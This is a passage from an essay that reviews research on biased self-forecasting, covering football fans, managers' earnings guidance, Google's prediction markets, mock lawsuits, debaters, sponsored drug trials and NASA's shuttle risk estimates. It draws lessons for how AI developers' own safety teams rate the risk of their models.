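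The refusals also made fans somewhat less happy. In *Does it pay to bet on your favourite to win?*, Kossuth, Powdthavee and colleagues (2020) gave England supporters £3 before each of six matches at the 2018 World Cup. In some rounds the supporters chose whether to keep the money or bet it, and in others a coin toss put it on England or on the opponent. Supporters who bet on England were no happier for it after a win, but their happiness fell sharply after a defeat. Those with money on the opponent had steadier moods. The study was exploratory and had only 94 participants.

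If fans will pay to avoid betting against their team, their bets exaggerate their optimism. In *The Price of Identity* (2023), Donkor, Götte and colleagues tried to separate belief from loyalty by asking soccer fans for probabilities as well as bets. Nearly 800 fans in Kenya and 1,600 in the United Kingdom placed almost 40,000 bets during the 2021–22 Premier League season, according to *What soccer fans can teach us about the rationale*, an article from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute.

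Fans overestimated their own team's chance of winning by 10–18%, which would turn a true 50% into 55–59%. They did so even when the researchers showed them professional forecasts. They also put 20% more of their betting budget on their own team than on neutral ones. Donkor and colleagues estimate that overoptimism accounts for 30–44% of that extra money and reluctance to bet against the team for the rest. This estimate depends on their model of how people divide money between bets. The total cost was modest, at 0.5–2.7% of the betting budget, according to a project summary from the Swiss university UniDistance.

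### Safety forecasts without a season of results

Staff who forecast their own model's safety are attached to one side, as fans are, but they rarely learn whether they were right. The NFL fans saw their team's result almost every week and stayed optimistic, so developers can't assume that experience alone would correct a similar bias, even if they could often check their forecasts of catastrophe. Nobody showed the fans how far their predictions favoured their own team, and Massey and colleagues allow that more explicit feedback might work better.

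A safety team might also learn only partially, as the fans did. It might correctly recognise that its new model is more dangerous than the last one and still underestimate the danger of both. Giving the new model a higher danger rating would show that the team can tell which model is more dangerous, but not that either rating is accurate.

The size of the fans' bias is a poor guide to the size of a developer's. NFL teams' chances of winning ranged from about 10% to 90%, and the bias was largest for even games. A catastrophe may have a chance of 1% or less, and none of these studies tested events that rare. The Premier League fans' stated probabilities are the closest match to a risk rating. A fan who puts an even chance at 57% has raised the odds of winning by about a third. If a developer lowered the odds of a catastrophe by the same factor, a 1% risk would become roughly 0.75%, a much smaller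 error than the fans' picks alone might suggest.

Reluctance to hedge could affect a risk report without changing what anyone believes. An employee who privately considers a model dangerous may feel disloyal writing that down, much as a fan feels disloyal accepting a $5 bet on their team's defeat. The published risk rating would then be too low because of strategic reporting, not desirability bias. Anonymous forecasts might not remove this reluctance, because people in Tang and colleagues' experiments felt it even in private. However, safety evaluators, unlike the fans, are supposed to find faults, and they may show loyalty to the company or the public by reporting a danger.

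## Company managers who forecast their own earnings

Unlike football fans, managers who forecast their own company's profits have inside knowledge and some control over the result, as AI developers do with their models. Their jobs and wealth can depend on the forecast. They also leave a long public record of forecasts that can be checked against actual profits, which companies announce within months.

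### What managers publish, and what they gain from it

Earnings guidance is a company's public forecast of its own profit, usually stated per share. It is voluntary in the United States. Managers may give a single figure, such as $1.00 a share, or a range, such as 90 cents to $1.10. Some give just a minimum or a maximum, and others say only that they are "bullish". The audited earnings report later shows how accurate the forecast was.

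*Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2002) describes reasons for managers to bias their earnings forecasts in either direction. A high forecast can persuade investors and directors to keep the managers of a struggling company, or make a hostile takeover less likely. A low forecast can discourage competitors from entering a profitable market. Managers whom investors catch biasing forecasts also risk what stock traders call a "liar's discount", the lower share price of a company whose management has misled analysts before.

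Until 1973 the US Securities and Exchange Commission kept forecasts out of official company filings because it doubted that such market penalties were enough to make managers truthful. A 1995 law protected good-faith forecasts from lawsuits, though critics called it a "license to lie". Managers lose the protection if a plaintiff proves that they knew the forecast was false. A manager who sincerely believes an optimistic forecast is therefore safer in court than one who doesn't, as under California's AI statute.

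### More bias where it is harder to detect

Rogers and Stocken tested whether these incentives predict the errors in guidance. They collected 955 forecasts from 600 US companies between 1996 and 2000, using each company's first forecast of its annual earnings. Managers issued these forecasts an average of 191 days before the financial year ended. To measure the error, the researchers subtracted reported earnings per share from the forecast and divided by the share price. A company that forecast $2.00 a share, earned $1.70 and had a share price of $20 would have an error of 0.30 / 20 = 0.015. The average error in the sample was close to this, so managers were too optimistic overall.

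The researchers also scored how hard each company's earnings were to forecast, using signs such as how much stock analysts disagreed and how much their past errors had varied. They reasoned that when earnings swing widely, investors can't easily tell a dishonest forecast from an unlucky one.

When earnings were hard to forecast, managers of companies close to bankruptcy made more optimistic forecasts than managers of healthy ones. Under the same conditions, managers made more pessimistic forecasts in industries where a few firms make most of the sales, and so have the most to lose from new competitors, than in more competitive industries. Both patterns were statistically reliable. Rogers and Stocken report in the abstract of the version published in 2005 that they also considered incentives from lawsuits and from managers' trading in their own shares. Opposite biases like these can cancel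 out, which may be one reason some earlier studies found no bias in the average forecast.

Rogers and Stocken conclude that managers distort their forecasts strategically, publishing numbers they don't believe. Motivated reasoning could produce the same pattern. If next year's earnings could plausibly be anywhere from $1 to $3, a worried manager can find reasons that seem sound to expect $2.50. *The Interactive Role of Difficulty and Incentives in Explaining the Annual Earnings* (2016) offers this explanation for stock analysts, whose forecasts tend to start high and come down during the year. Analysts have an incentive to please the managers they cover, and when earnings are hard to forecast, the wider range of plausible outcomes makes it easier to justify an optimistic number.

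Part of the distressed companies' optimism might also have a statistical explanation. If a failing company occasionally suffers a huge loss but never makes a huge gain, a manager who honestly forecasts the most likely result will make forecasts that are too high on average. This doesn't explain why forecasts from companies in concentrated industries tended to be pessimistic.

Managers' forecasts were more optimistic when their company's shares had done worse than those of similar companies in the preceding months. Rogers and Stocken infer that, despite the managers' inside knowledge, their forecasts left out information that investors had.

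Investors partly corrected for the bias. When managers forecast higher earnings than analysts expected, share prices rose less if the company's circumstances suggested that the forecast was too optimistic. When managers forecast lower earnings than analysts expected, investors at first believed them, although these forecasts were on average about as over-optimistic as the higher ones. Share prices adjusted only over the following weeks. A forecaster can evidently gain credibility by reporting bad news and still understate how bad it is.

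### Overconfident chief executives

Temperament also contributes to managers' forecasting errors, and it varies even among managers with similar incentives. Hribar and Yang (2016), in *CEO Overconfidence and Management Forecasting*, used stock options to identify overconfident chief executives. These options let the holder buy company shares at a fixed price. A cautious executive would use the options and sell the shares once the price had risen far enough, since their salary and career already depend on the company. Hribar and Yang called an executive overconfident if the executive had, at least twice, held on to usable options when the share price was on average 67% or more above the fixed price.

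The sample covered 28,211 annual forecasts by large US companies from 2001 to 2010. Companies missed 42% of these forecasts, earning less than the single figure or the bottom of the range they had given. The odds of a miss were about 1.2 times as high under an overconfident executive, after adjustment for company size, profitability, how early the forecast came and other factors. If other executives missed 40% of the time, overconfident ones would miss about 44% of the time. Overconfident executives also gave narrower ranges, by about 15% of the average width.

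These executives were risking their own money on the company's success, which suggests that their optimism was sincere, as it does for fans who bet on their own team. They might instead have had good news that the market didn't, but then they should not have missed their forecasts more often. A more serious problem is that executives can meet the definition only if the share price has already risen a lot, so the measure may partly pick out companies whose rapid growth was about to slow.

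Hribar and Yang therefore tried a second measure, which compared how often newspapers and magazines called an executive "confident" or "optimistic" with how often they used words such as "cautious" or "frugal". In 7,822 forecasts by Fortune 500 companies, the results were in the same direction but only marginally significant. The two measures barely correlated (0.04), so at least one is a poor measure of personality. Neither shows that executives were optimistic because they wanted high profits. In this research, overconfidence includes both expecting too much and being too sure.

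### Too sure without being too hopeful

A long-running survey of finance chiefs lets researchers separate excessive hope from excessive certainty. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) asked US financial executives each quarter from 2001 to 2011 to forecast the coming year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Each executive gave a best guess, a low figure and a high figure, judging that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below the low figure and a one-in-ten chance of exceeding the high one. If these judgments were well calibrated, the return would land between the two figures 80% of the time.

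"Managerial Miscalibration" examined 13,346 forecasts in which executives gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return over the next year. The actual return fell within the range 36.3% of the time. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of past yearly returns spanned 42.2 points. Executives who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects. Only 5% to 8% of the executives invited to each survey responded, so the sample may not be typical.

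Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) extended the survey in *The Persistence of Miscalibration* and found that the later forecasts did even worse, with only 24% of ranges containing the actual return. Yet the executives' average forecast and the average return were both about 5.0%. Their ranges were too narrow, but their forecasts showed no wishful thinking on average, even though they presumably wanted the market to rise.

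Experience helped only a little. After a return fell outside their range, executives widened the next range by about 2 points, from 12.3 points, but it needed to be roughly 40 points wide. They widened it by 3 points after the first miss and not at all by the ninth. Executives whose early ranges were the narrowest adjusted least.

Forecasters who give ranges that are too narrow can badly underestimate the chance of a rare disaster. Boutros and colleagues calculate that the executives' ranges implied an average standard deviation of 5.5 points, compared with 17.1 for actual returns. The index has lost 12.5% or more in one year out of ten since 1950. Someone who expected a 5% gain with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, and assumed a normal distribution, would put the chance of such a loss below one in a thousand. An AI safety team could underestimate the risk of a catastrophe in the same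 way even if it had no wish to find its model safe, so a risk rating that proved far too low would be weak evidence of desirability bias.

### Forecasting low, and holding back bad news

Managers who want a high share price may still prefer to issue a low forecast. Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share and its managers privately agree. If the managers issue guidance of 95 cents, the analysts will probably lower their forecasts, and the company can then beat them by reporting $1.00. Hribar and Yang cite two studies, by Matsumoto and by Cotter and colleagues, which suggest that companies use guidance this way. They also cite evidence that share prices fall more when a company misses forecasts than they rise when it beats them. Fear of lawsuits gives managers another reason to release bad news early, since shareholders have less to complain about if the company warned them.

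Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, concluded that managers delay bad news on average. They reasoned that if managers leak good news at once but let bad news accumulate, share prices should move more when the bad news comes out, and they found that prices did. However, Rogers and Stocken found that investors discount optimistic guidance but accept bad news at face value. That alone could make prices react more to bad news, even if managers released everything promptly.

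Researchers can't see what managers know but don't disclose. In *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*, Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019) treated unusually heavy short selling (investors betting that a share price will fall) as a sign that managers had private bad news. They found that companies with more of this short selling disclosed less bad news. *Peter DeMarzo*, an article from Stanford's business school, describes a theoretical model by DeMarzo, Kremer and Acharya in which executives hold back a warning until the whole market is falling, when it will do less damage.

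Managers' personal trading gives clearer evidence that they shape forecasts in both directions. *Managerial Incentives and Management Forecast Precision* reports that before managers sold their own shares, their good-news forecasts were more precise than other forecasts and their bad-news forecasts were vaguer. Before they bought shares, the pattern reversed. A vague forecast presumably moves the share price less, so both patterns would have helped managers get a better price. The effect was stronger where investors had more trouble judging how precise the managers' information was. Wishful thinking does not easily explain why the slant depended on whether managers were about to sell or buy.

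How soon managers receive their pay also seems to matter. According to *Managers Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures*, managers who have to wait longer for their shares and options disclose bad news more readily. They have less to gain from keeping the share price up for a few months.

A developer has similar freedom in how it words a risk report. It could give the exact figure for a reassuring test result and describe an alarming one only as "some concerning behaviour" without saying anything false.

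### Employees who bet on their own company's projects

Earnings guidance reflects the views of a few executives and what they want investors to believe. Prediction markets inside companies better reflect what ordinary employees expect. Employees might, for example, trade a contract that pays one unit of play money if a project finishes on time. A price of 0.60 then implies a 60% chance that it will.

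*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) analysed prediction markets at Google, Ford and a basic materials conglomerate, called Firm X in the version published in 2015. Successful traders could win modest prizes at Google and Ford, and recognition at Firm X.

| Markets | Who could bet | Typical question | Leaning | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | All employees | Will the project meet its deadline? | Optimistic | Bias essentially gone by the end |
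| Ford, car features | Staff with relevant expertise | Will a focus group like this feature? | Optimistic | Unknown, as the format changed after two weeks |
| Ford, sales | Staff with relevant expertise | How many of this model will sell in a given week? | Mildly optimistic at most | Other pricing errors faded |
| Firm X | 58 hand-picked employees | Will a commodity price exceed this level? | Almost none | Accurate from the start |

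Google's prediction markets provide the most detail. An earlier study, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), covers 1,463 traders and 270 markets from 2005 to 2007. Traders overpriced outcomes that would be good for Google by 10 percentage points. Averaged across trades in questions with two possible answers, the good outcome was priced at 46% but happened about 20% of the time.

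The optimism arose in markets on whether projects would finish on schedule. Employees showed no reliable optimism about product quality or the number of users, and they were pessimistic about news from outside the company. New employees, people working on the project, and their friends were more likely than others to bet on success. Experienced programmers at the California headquarters were less optimistic and made more money, and their bets helped make prices more accurate.

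Some employees may have bet on their own projects to impress their bosses, since Google displayed the prices on its internal home page. Cowgill and Zitzewitz think this is only a partial explanation. On days when Google's share price rose by 2%, traders priced good outcomes 3 to 4 points higher, and the effect disappeared within two days. A temporary good mood explains that better than an attempt to impress anyone. New employees, most of them straight from university, may have mistaken the company's ambitious targets for forecasts, in which case their optimism would reflect inexperience rather than desire.

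Project staff would normally know best whether they were on schedule, yet they erred in the direction that suited them. An AI developer's safety staff may resemble Google's experienced programmers more than its project teams if they did not build the model. But the difference between safety staff and the model's builders may be small if they share an office, friends and a release date.

The bias at Google declined partly because traders with poor results stopped trading, while successful ones stayed and bet against the optimists. That may be why the bias faded at Google but not among the football fans. An AI company has no equivalent process unless it tracks the accuracy of its evaluators' forecasts and gives the better forecasters more say.

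Firm X's employees were probably less biased because they forecast commodity prices and economic news, which they couldn't control and wouldn't be blamed for. They also had more practice, averaging 220 trades each compared with 48 at Google. It is unclear from the study which difference mattered. At Ford, traders could express optimism only by buying, so their apparent optimism about car features may partly reflect a preference for buying over selling.

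### Comparing earnings guidance with safety ratings

Researchers found these biases by comparing managers' numerical forecasts with actual earnings. Hribar and Yang excluded guidance that managers gave only in words, because they had no objective way to decide whether the company had missed it. Rogers and Stocken also kept only single figures and ranges. Both studies' criteria would exclude AI risk ratings, which don't give a number to compare with a result.

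Even when a forecast gives a number and a date, comparing it with the result is an imperfect check if the forecaster can influence that result. Rogers and Stocken cite evidence by Kasznik that managers who have published a forecast sometimes adjust their accounts to match it. Auditors limit these adjustments. An AI developer that chooses its own safety tests has a similar opportunity to make its results match its forecast.

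Stocken told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that managers are less likely to manipulate forecasts when they are more likely to be caught. By that reasoning, ratings of catastrophic risk should be unusually prone to bias in either direction. This is an extrapolation, because every company in Rogers and Stocken's sample eventually had to report its earnings.

Investors reading a troubled company's guidance can look up how similar companies' forecasts turned out and discount the guidance accordingly. Without such a record, even a reader who is sure an AI developer's rating is biased can't tell how much to correct it.

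## Experts and negotiators assigned to a side

Managers choose their companies and fans choose their teams, so some of their optimism may come from whatever drew them there. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) cites a study in which practising lawyers' forecasts of their own cases favoured their clients, but lawyers also partly choose whom they represent. Other researchers have removed that choice by assigning people to a side and showing everyone the same evidence.

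### Forensic experts who thought they had a client

In some US states, a court can keep a sex offender confined after their prison sentence ends if it finds that they are likely to offend again. The prosecution and the defence can each hire a psychologist or psychiatrist to assess that risk. The experts' ethical codes require them to be objective no matter who hired them.

Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested whether forensic experts favour the side that hires them. The researchers offered 118 experienced practitioners a two-day workshop on the relevant psychological tests in exchange for some paid consulting, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. They led some practitioners to believe they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the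 defence. In all, 108 experts scored the same four offenders from genuine case records, using two standard risk-assessment instruments.

Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The gap was largest for one offender, at 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average prosecution expert rated that offender as more dangerous than about 80% of the defence experts did.

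The bias was much greater on the more subjective of the two instruments, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. The Static-99R is scored mostly from facts in the offender's record, such as age and previous convictions, while the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised requires the expert to judge traits such as superficial charm or lack of remorse. Two experts who count convictions will usually get the same number, but they can honestly disagree about whether an apology shows remorse. The checklist has 20 items, so an expert who gives their own side the benefit of the doubt on several of them can end up with a very different total.

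Comparing the two sides shows that at least one was biased, but it doesn't show which one, or whether the experts believed their scores. An expert who hoped for more work from the same client might have deliberately changed a score in the client's favor (strategic reporting). Experiments in which participants made predictions about lawsuits are better evidence of what people believe, because the researchers paid them for accuracy.

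### One lawsuit, read from two sides

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports the best-known of these experiments. Autor's MIT lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe the procedure in detail. Participants worked in pairs and read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist (the plaintiff) and the other played the driver (the defendant). Both knew they had read the same pages.

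The pair had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. If they failed, they had to accept the decision of a judge who had read the same material. The judge had awarded $30,560, but neither of them knew this. Every five minutes without a deal cost each of them $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money. Before negotiating, both predicted the judge's award and said what they thought a neutral person would consider fair. A prediction within $5,000 of the real award earned a $1 bonus.

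People assigned to the plaintiff's side consistently predicted higher awards than those assigned to the defendant's side. In a 1993 experiment with 160 people, the average gap was $14,527. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested an exercise meant to reduce the bias, in which business students listed the weaknesses of their own case. Among pairs who had not done the exercise, the average gap was $21,783, or about 70% of what the judge awarded.

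Across all the business students, pairs who failed to settle had been $41,800 apart in their predictions on average, compared with $6,562 for pairs who reached a deal. This difference alone doesn't prove that biased predictions prevent deals, since a stubborn person might both predict a favourable award and refuse to compromise.

### Learning the role after reading

The 1995 experiment addressed that objection by varying when participants learned their role. Some learned it before they read the testimony. Others learned it just before negotiating, after they had read the testimony, predicted the award and judged what was fair. Among pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them late.

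Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, calculate that knowing the role first also widened the gap between the plaintiff's and the defendant's predictions, by $25,491 or 0.93 standard deviations. This confirms that the role caused the bias but is little evidence of how it did so, because the people who learned their role late made their predictions before they had a side to favour.

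The settlement rates are more informative on that point. Once bargaining began, everyone had a role and the same amount of money to gain or lose. If people could easily bend their view of a case to suit their interests, those who learned their role late should have become just as stubborn as those who learned it early, but they mostly did not. According to Autor, the researchers had expected this because they thought it was easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards. On this account, people who know their side while reading notice the helpful testimony and find fault with the rest, then form an honest opinion from a one-sided impression of the evidence.

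Another possible explanation is that people who learned their role late felt bound by the prediction and fair settlement they had already written down. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of reading the case without knowing their role.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the order test in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their role first again settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller. Schwardmann and colleagues report that the effect on predictions of the award fell from 0.93 standard deviations to 0.39. Hippel and Hoeppner consider the replication successful, which is generous, because their own Bayesian analysis assigned most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect on settlement.

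They also found that how participants weighed the legal arguments statistically accounted for the whole effect that knowing their role had on settlement. This supports the idea that the bias arises when people weigh the evidence. But in the original procedure, participants rated the importance of 16 arguments, eight for each side, only after negotiating. If the replication kept that order, some of the slant in the ratings may have come from the half-hour negotiation.

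Professional negotiators seem to show this bias too. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein surveyed teachers' union and school board representatives about which other school districts made a fair comparison for their pay talks. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, count the results as evidence of the same bias outside the laboratory. But the representatives had not been randomly assigned to their employers, and Autor points out that their answers may have been strategic. A union negotiator has a reason to name well-paid districts whatever they privately think.

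### Forty minutes as an advocate

Spamann tested whether legal training protects people from bias toward their assigned side, using a mock Supreme Court argument in a class on company law. The case, *U.S. v. Newman*, concerned insider trading. In each group of three, one student argued for the government, one argued for the defendant, and one played a judge. In most semesters, students had 15 to 30 minutes to read a short summary and 10 minutes for the argument. Afterwards, 391 students predicted in an anonymous survey who would win in the real court.

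50% of the students who had argued the government's side thought it would win, compared with 40% of the judges and 20% of the students who had argued for the defendant. The assignment therefore created a gap of 30 percentage points within 40 minutes or less. The gap was almost the same in one semester when students had their roles for five days before the argument.

Before the survey, Spamann reminded some students that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. Among students who received their roles in class, the gap was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it. That difference could easily be chance, but the samples were too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the reminder.

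Spamann notes that a gap of 30 points could arise even if 70% of the students were unaffected by their role. The students' stated probabilities leaned the same way as their picks, but this adds less evidence of bias than it seems to, because they first picked a winner and then said how sure they were, from 50% to 100%. Anyone whose role changed their pick therefore automatically landed on the other side of 50%.

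The students also may not have wanted their side to win. They had no money at stake, and they answered the survey after the argument was over. Spamann avoids the terms "optimism bias" and "motivated reasoning" for this reason. People who have just spent ten minutes making a case may simply have its arguments fresh in their minds. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* proposes the same mechanism for people with two conflicting roles, in which the arguments they made in the first role come to mind more easily in the second.

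### Debaters who come to believe their side

Debating competitions are a more demanding test, because the debaters are experienced and competitive and know that their side is assigned at random. Schwardmann and colleagues studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. In each round, the organisers announced a motion, such as one regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, and debaters then had 15 minutes to prepare for their assigned side.

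Just before each debate, the researchers asked debaters for two probabilities. One was the chance that a factual statement was true, chosen so that its truth would help one side. For the motion on free movement, the statement was that more than 35% of UK respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone. The other was the chance that the side supporting the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms. Debaters could win money for accuracy, under a scoring rule designed to make honest answers the best strategy.

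After 15 minutes of preparation, the two sides were 7 percentage points apart on the facts and 6 points apart on who would win elsewhere. Both gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the two sides said 46.5% and 53.5%, which are 7 points apart, their odds would differ by a factor of about 1.3. The gaps are much smaller than in the lawsuit experiments, but stated probabilities did shift, whereas they hardly changed when people stood to gain from a card.

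The debaters had little reason to want these outcomes, because the result of an old opinion survey was already fixed and a debater gained nothing when strangers on the same side won a different debate. They did have a position to defend, so the effect is closer to allegiance than to desirability bias in the strict sense. Schwardmann and colleagues call it self-persuasion.

The bias was also hard to remove. After an hour of hearing both sides, the debaters could name more of the opposing arguments, but the gap was still about 5 points on the facts and 8 points on who would win. On the second day of the online competitions, the gap on the facts was still about 80% as large as right after the debates. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 did not change the factual gap. It seemed to reduce the gap in confidence from 9 points to 5, but that change was not statistically significant.

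Debaters with more than the median years of experience had a factual gap of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the rest, but were just as biased about which side would win. The competitions' adjudicators, most of them experienced debaters, expected these biases. They predicted a factual gap of 10.5 points in the online competitions, where it was actually 7.8, and their prediction for the question of which side would win was almost exactly right.

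The way debaters prepare explains part of the effect. On average, they came up with nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other. In a statistical model, this imbalance accounted for 44% of the effect on predictions of who would win but only 14% of the effect on factual beliefs, so something else must explain most of the shift in those beliefs. Debaters evidently don't correct for having searched harder for arguments on their own side.

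Self-persuasion may help people convince others. Adjudicators gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose initial beliefs matched their assigned side, though this result was only marginally significant. If sincere advocates are more convincing, an organisation that rewards persuasive reports could promote people who believe their own reports.

### Sponsors and favourite therapies

Scientists are supposed to settle such questions with data, and they publish enough for others to check whether their results tend to favor the side they support. The evidence is observational, because companies choose which trials to fund and researchers choose which treatments to believe in.

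*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviews 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. It was written for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research. Studies sponsored by manufacturers reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 60% of the other studies had favourable conclusions, about 80% of the sponsored ones would.

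The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks for bias, such as random assignment of patients, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often. This finding most closely matches the laboratory experiments, because writing a conclusion takes more judgment than reporting a measurement.

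The more favourable results could have other explanations. A company may fund large trials only for drugs that it has good reason to expect will work. It may also choose a weak competitor for comparison, give the competitor at a poor dose, or leave disappointing trials unpublished, and it can do all of this knowingly. But selecting good drugs can't fully explain the results. Heres and colleagues found in 2006 that 90% of manufacturer-funded head-to-head trials of newer antipsychotic drugs favoured the sponsor's product, and that the same two drugs could each beat the other depending on who had paid for the trial.

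In psychotherapy research, the allegiance is usually to a theory or a method. Researchers who developed a therapy, trained in it or argued for it tend to find that it works better than its rivals. Luborsky and colleagues (1999) examined 29 comparisons of treatments and found a correlation of 0.85 between researchers' allegiance and their results, which is unusually high. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses and found a moderate average correlation of 0.26.

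Psychologists disagree about whether the correlation between researchers' allegiance to a therapy and their trial results shows bias. Leykin and DeRubeis argued in 2009 that the correlation alone is not evidence of bias. Researchers may favour a therapy because earlier trials showed that it worked. Raters often infer allegiance from the published article, whose introduction the researchers wrote when they already knew the results. Enthusiasts may also train therapists better in the method they favour, so that patients really do improve more in that trial than they would elsewhere. A 2011 meta-analysis by Munder and colleagues supports the bias explanation, because it found a stronger association in trials with weaker methods, and a real difference between therapies should not depend on the quality of the trial.

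None of these studies isolates allegiance as well as the lawsuit experiment did, but they suggest that professional training and a written protocol don't eliminate its influence. They also suggest that allegiance can affect what people choose to compare, well before anyone writes a conclusion.

### Knowing the employer before the first test

An AI developer's safety team is like the participants who learned their role before reading. Its members know whose model they are assessing when they design the tests, read the transcripts and decide which odd results to re-examine. By the time they state a risk rating, asking them to be neutral may achieve as little as Spamann's reminder did. Colleagues who review the draft for weaknesses also know which side they are on.

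The experiments also suggest that the effect would be largest in the parts of a safety assessment that rely most on subjective judgment. Deciding whether a strange passage in a model's reasoning shows a hidden aim or just confusion is like judging remorse, and ratings of misalignment depend heavily on such judgments. The effect would be smaller for counts of how often a model completed a hacking task, which are more like counts of convictions.

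A safety team's role is less clear than a plaintiff's. The company employs the team's members and may ask them to write the argument that a model is safe enough to release, which would make them advocates. If their job is instead to find faults, self-persuasion could raise their estimate of the risk. In the experiments, people drifted towards the position they had to defend, so the direction of the bias would depend on which job the team thinks it has.

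A researcher could adapt Murrie's design by telling half of a group of outside evaluators that their client was the developer and the other half that it was a regulator. The difference between the two groups' ratings would measure the effect of the client's identity over a few days of work, but not the additional effect of working at the developer for years.

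## NASA's estimates of space shuttle failure

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, also examined how likely NASA had thought such a disaster to be. NASA was in much the same position as an AI developer assessing the safety of its own model. It had built a complex system, wanted to keep using it, and estimated the chance of catastrophe itself.

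### A thousandfold disagreement

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

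The managers' figure seems to have been a target that they came to treat as a forecast. They did not get it by counting failures. A NASA safety document from February 1985 argued that because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, called one failure in 100,000 uses a "design objective" and said that the shuttle's boosters met it. Some new employees at Google may likewise have treated the company's deadlines as forecasts.

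Managers also gave the same estimate, 1 in 100,000, for different things. Silveira used it for the boosters, while Feynman heard it for the main engines and for the whole vehicle. These estimates are inconsistent. A shuttle had two boosters and three main engines, and if each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying it, the risk from those five parts alone would be about 1 in 20,000, five times the estimate for the whole vehicle.

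Feynman doesn't set out the engineers' calculations, but he gives his own for the main engine. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, 13 of them in the first half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each flight used an engine for about 500 seconds, so the chance of a surprise was 1 in 500 per engine per flight, not counting known problems that NASA had not solved. He put the risk of failure for the whole shuttle at around 1%.

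Engineers disagreed about how likely the shuttle's main engines were to fail. Those at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance, those at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. This is the order one would expect if a stake in the engine lowered people's estimates, but there was only one consultant, and Rocketdyne's engineers presumably knew the engine best.

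### How NASA received the outside estimates

By 1986, solid-fuel rockets like the shuttle's boosters had flown nearly 2,900 times, and Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Many of these were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature rocket. He thought NASA might do better than 1 in 100 with special care, but doubted it could achieve 1 in 1,000. The shuttle had two boosters, so its risk from them would be double these figures.

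NASA had seen similar numbers before the accident. It had to commission risk studies because the shuttle was due to launch Galileo, a space probe carrying plutonium. According to Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the first study found a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40. NASA replaced this with an "engineering judgment" of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that the study had gathered failure data and then disregarded them, "apparently per sponsor direction". NASA's Johnson Space Center did its own analysis and put the probability of booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

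*Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) reports that NASA required analysts to use its own experts' opinions as data, which left them little freedom to disagree. Those experts put booster failure at 1 in 100,000 without any formal analysis. Early studies based on that figure estimated a risk of one in several thousand for the whole shuttle. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports that an analyst named Weatherwax reached an estimate of 1 in 35.

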